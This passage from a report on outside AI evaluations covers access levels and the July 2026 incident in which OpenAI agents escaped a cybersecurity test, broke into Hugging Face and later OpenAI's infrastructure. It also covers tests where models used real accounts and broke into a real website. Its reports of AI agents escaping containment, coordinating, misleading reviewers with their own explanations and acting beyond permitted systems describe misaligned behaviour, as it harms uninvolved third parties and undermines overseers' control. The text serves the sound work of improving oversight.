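| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read the answers | Minimal information, such as a list of its safeguards | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
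| AL2 | Also train it on their own data and see some of its internal calculations | Substantial information, such as how the developer ran its own tests | Releases with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Examine and alter its internal workings in full | Comprehensive information, such as complete internal test reports | Very large advances, or releases that depend on the result |

Naming an access level would make a broken promise easier to spot, for example if a contract provided for AL2 but the evaluator could only send prompts. Deeper access also makes it easier to steal a model or copy the methods behind it, so Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site work. They think these measures can probably contain the risks, but their evidence is mainly experience in other industries. They also did not count how many evaluations met each level,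 so their review supports only a general impression that time and access are scarce.

### Six days with the records of an attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. When an investigation begins after an event, the parties can still agree on its scope before the investigators see the evidence. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the records at its San Francisco offices.

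OpenAI set the main limit on the investigation's scope by defining the relevant period as 7 to 13 July, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary of the findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by listing what this excluded: earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

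Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, argued that the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report on a single week.

METR had a broader investigation in mind. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, it published an outline of how outsiders should examine such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The earlier training incidents might have helped answer those questions, but they were out of scope.

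The two-day visit originally planned would have produced a misleading report. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days they eventually spent there. They did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until the final day, in mid-August. With a fixed deadline, the report would have been on time but would have lacked this finding, which was one of the main ones.

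The three researchers also had far more material than they could read. OpenAI shared over 1,000 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and the researchers could study them only on the premises. They stayed until ten each night and gave much of the reading to AI agents that used models similar to those involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the rogue agents' own explanations. As Mother Jones noted, the report acknowledges that AI agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

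Evaluators can estimate how often the AI's summaries contain serious errors by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves. If they checked 60 transcripts and found no serious errors in the summaries, the rule of three would give an approximate upper bound of 5% on the error rate. At an hour per transcript, this would take three people about two and a half working days, over 40% of their time on site, and each transcript may take longer. When agreeing on access to records, the developer and evaluators therefore have to consider volume as well as permission, because a developer could grant every request and still leave the evaluators unable to understand what they had received.

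METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation. It stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report indicated otherwise. This is more reassuring than no statement, but OpenAI could still have made unmarked redactions that METR considered unimportant.

The report appeared in late August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI released its own account and its plan for stronger security at the same time. Readers could compare the two accounts immediately, but they had no independent assessment of whether the plan would work, because the researchers' terms did not cover that question.

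### When a test reaches real systems

If a model will attack computers, the agreed scope must also cover which systems the model may touch and what it may do there, because a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part.

Britain's AI Security Institute had written down part of this boundary for a test that began on 25 July 2026. It told the models which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as off limits. It also switched off safeguards that would have hidden the models' full abilities. It gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but did not tell them explicitly what else they could do online. Some of the models then used real accounts and services outside the test.

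OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The institute thinks the missing instruction may have contributed. A list of forbidden systems offers weak protection when a model can reach the whole internet, because nobody can name everything it should leave alone. It would be safer to list what the model may use and forbid everything else, though a model that ignores its instructions would also need technical barriers.

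Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, intended its tests to be isolated from the internet and told the models that they were, but it had configured the environment wrongly. The name of one fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. The written scope was clear, but the environment did not match it. Before a test starts, someone should therefore confirm that the environment is closed and that no invented name belongs to a real organisation.

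These failures also reduced the amount of testing, because the institute stopped the related evaluations and Irregular paused its own. Cutting off internet access would prevent most such accidents, but it could also make a model look less capable than it would be when used by an attacker with ordinary tools. Evaluators could keep some of the realism by copying approved tools into the closed environment beforehand.

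The parties also need to agree who to tell when something goes wrong, and how soon. The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. It may have needed that time to establish what had happened. An agreement could require a brief warning within a day and a full account later.

OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees scope with outside testers. The review was to cover how it identifies risky evaluations, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, how testers isolate and monitor the models, and what should make them stop testing. OpenAI also promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents and said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve shared practice, but it did not commit to any particular rule.

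Stricter approval is reasonable after a model has broken into a stranger's website, but it also gives the developer another ground for refusing a test whose results might embarrass it. The agreement could require the developer to give written reasons for any refusal and allow the evaluator to publish them, with dangerous details removed.
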